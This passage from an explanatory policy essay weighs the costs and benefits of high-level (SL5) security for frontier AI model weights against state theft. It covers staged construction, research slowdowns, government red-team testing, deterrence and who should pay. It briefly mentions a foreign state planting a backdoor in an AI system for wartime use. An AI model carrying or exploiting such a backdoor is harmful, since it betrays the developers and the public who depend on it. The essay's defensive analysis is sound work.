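Suppose *p* is 30%, *r* is 50%, *L* is $200 billion and *K* is $20 billion. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published good estimates of the first three. Building the whole facility now has an expected benefit of $30 billion, or $10 billion after costs.

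The developer could instead spend $5 billion now on the parts that take longest and the other $15 billion only if it learns that an attack is coming. In the 30% of cases where it learns this, it spends the $15 billion and avoids an expected $100 billion loss. The average gain is 0.3 × $85 billion − $5 billion, or $20.5 billion. This is about twice the gain from building everything immediately, because the developer usually doesn't have to spend the other $15 billion.

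The advantage of building in stages depends on early warning. If the developer learns of the danger in time in only half of the cases, the expected gain from building in stages falls to $7.75 billion, less than from building everything now. The two plans break even at about 59%. Spies normally keep their priorities secret, so a developer that builds in stages needs good intelligence, probably from the government, or a trigger based on its own models' abilities.

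### Slower research and the race with rivals

Strict security could erase a developer's lead even if nobody steals anything. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival and new security rules slow its research by 10%. It then loses 1.2 months of its lead every year. A theft that gives the rival its current model would erase all six months at once, so the rules protect the lead only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If they slow research by half, the developer loses six months a year, and the rules would at best break even, by preventing a theft that was otherwise certain.

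The size of the slowdown is therefore one of the main factors in the argument. A developer can reduce it by preparing the building and chips now and imposing the strictest working rules later. It can also apply those rules only to its most valuable models.

A common standard would deal with part of the problem, because competitors that follow the same rules all slow down together. Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them. Anthropic would also let developers in a credible safety regime stop treating each other as threats to their model weights and plan their defences around attackers outside it. But a domestic standard doesn't slow foreign competitors, so the argument over the lead would continue between countries.

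### Defences that a state might still beat

Some experts RAND consulted thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, and IAPS points out that foreign attackers frequently breach even highly secure government systems.

SL5 can be worth building even if it stops only some attacks. In the earlier example, the whole facility pays for itself if it stops at least a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It can also help by delaying a theft until the model is out of date, or by forcing a state to use people and secret techniques that it wanted for other targets. These benefits don't justify telling the public that the weights are safe.

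A more practical danger is that developers adopt the easy parts of SL5, skip the isolation and supply-chain rules, and still claim the level. Government testers could expose this. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. Such tests would give much better evidence than a checklist, although the testers might miss something a hostile state could find.

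Governments can also try to make an attack less attractive. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Deterrence could reduce the number of attempts, but a government has to detect a theft and identify the thief before it can retaliate, so deterrence depends on some of the same monitoring as the technical defences.

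### When ideas matter more than weights

A rival that steals a training method may not need the weights. Even without theft, progress in algorithms makes old models cheaper to reproduce. If the computing needed halves every eight months, the rate in RAND's study of algorithmic insights, a model that took $1 billion of computing to train would cost $125 million to reproduce two years later.

This weakens the case for guarding old weights for a long time, but there is still a case for guarding new ones, because a lead may matter most in the first two years. A model that can automate research also blurs the distinction between weights and ideas, since a thief could use it to produce new ideas. Developers should therefore not spend their whole security budget on a building that stops large files from leaving while employees can still discuss the most valuable methods at home.

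### Who should pay

Nevo and IAPS argue that companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the damage from a breach. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the backdoor. Secrecy weakens the incentive further. According to IAPS, customers, investors and insurers can't reward good security if they don't know who has it, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023.

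In the earlier example, if the developer bears only a quarter of the $200 billion loss, building everything now costs it $12.5 billion more than it expects to gain. Building in stages reduces that shortfall to $2 billion. A public contribution slightly above $2 billion could persuade the developer to start, even though it would still pay most of the cost.

**Phased standards** would make all developers share the burden of security. IAPS recommends starting with today's best practices and later adding requirements strong enough to protect against attacks by states. Governments could then make compliance a condition of public contracts or exports.

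Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four ways of applying security rules to AI:

| Approach | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Rules for companies that sell AI to the US government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
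| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

They think government enforcement is most suitable if policymakers believe that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Enforcement would require a new law and an agency with enough experts to inspect the sites. But an SL5 requirement would be premature because nobody has yet shown that a frontier training cluster can meet it. Regulators could enforce a lower level first and use pilot facilities to find out which stricter rules work.

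**Public co-funding** makes the most sense for technology that every developer could use, such as tamper-resistant chips. A single company has little reason to pay for research that also protects its competitors. IAPS wants governments to fund work on side-channel attacks, hardware supply chains and the theft of weights. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance, but gave their highest scores for cost-effectiveness to cheaper projects, such as a shared library of security tools and specifications for testing by skilled attackers. Governments could do those cheaper projects first while engineers work out what an SL5 site would cost.

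The main risk of co-funding is that taxpayers pay rich companies for security they would have bought anyway. A government could limit this risk by funding only measures above the level that the law or the market already requires, and by withholding part of the money until after independent tests.

**Government facilities** would shift more of the cost and control to the state. Nevo envisages sites like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which the government would own and private partners would help run. This could solve problems that money alone can't, since the government can vet staff against intelligence records and share classified warnings. But companies may not want to train commercial models on government property, and a single national site would be an obvious target. Pilots that only run finished models would test the arrangement without requiring companies to move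 their research there.

**Protecting only the most capable models** would keep costs down under any of these arrangements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie stronger security to dangerous capabilities, and most experiments could continue on ordinary clusters. But a threshold that takes effect when a model passes a test comes years too late to change the design of buildings and chips. Developers therefore need an earlier trigger for construction, such as a forecast that they might cross the threshold within three years. On Anthropic's published expectations, that condition would already have been met.
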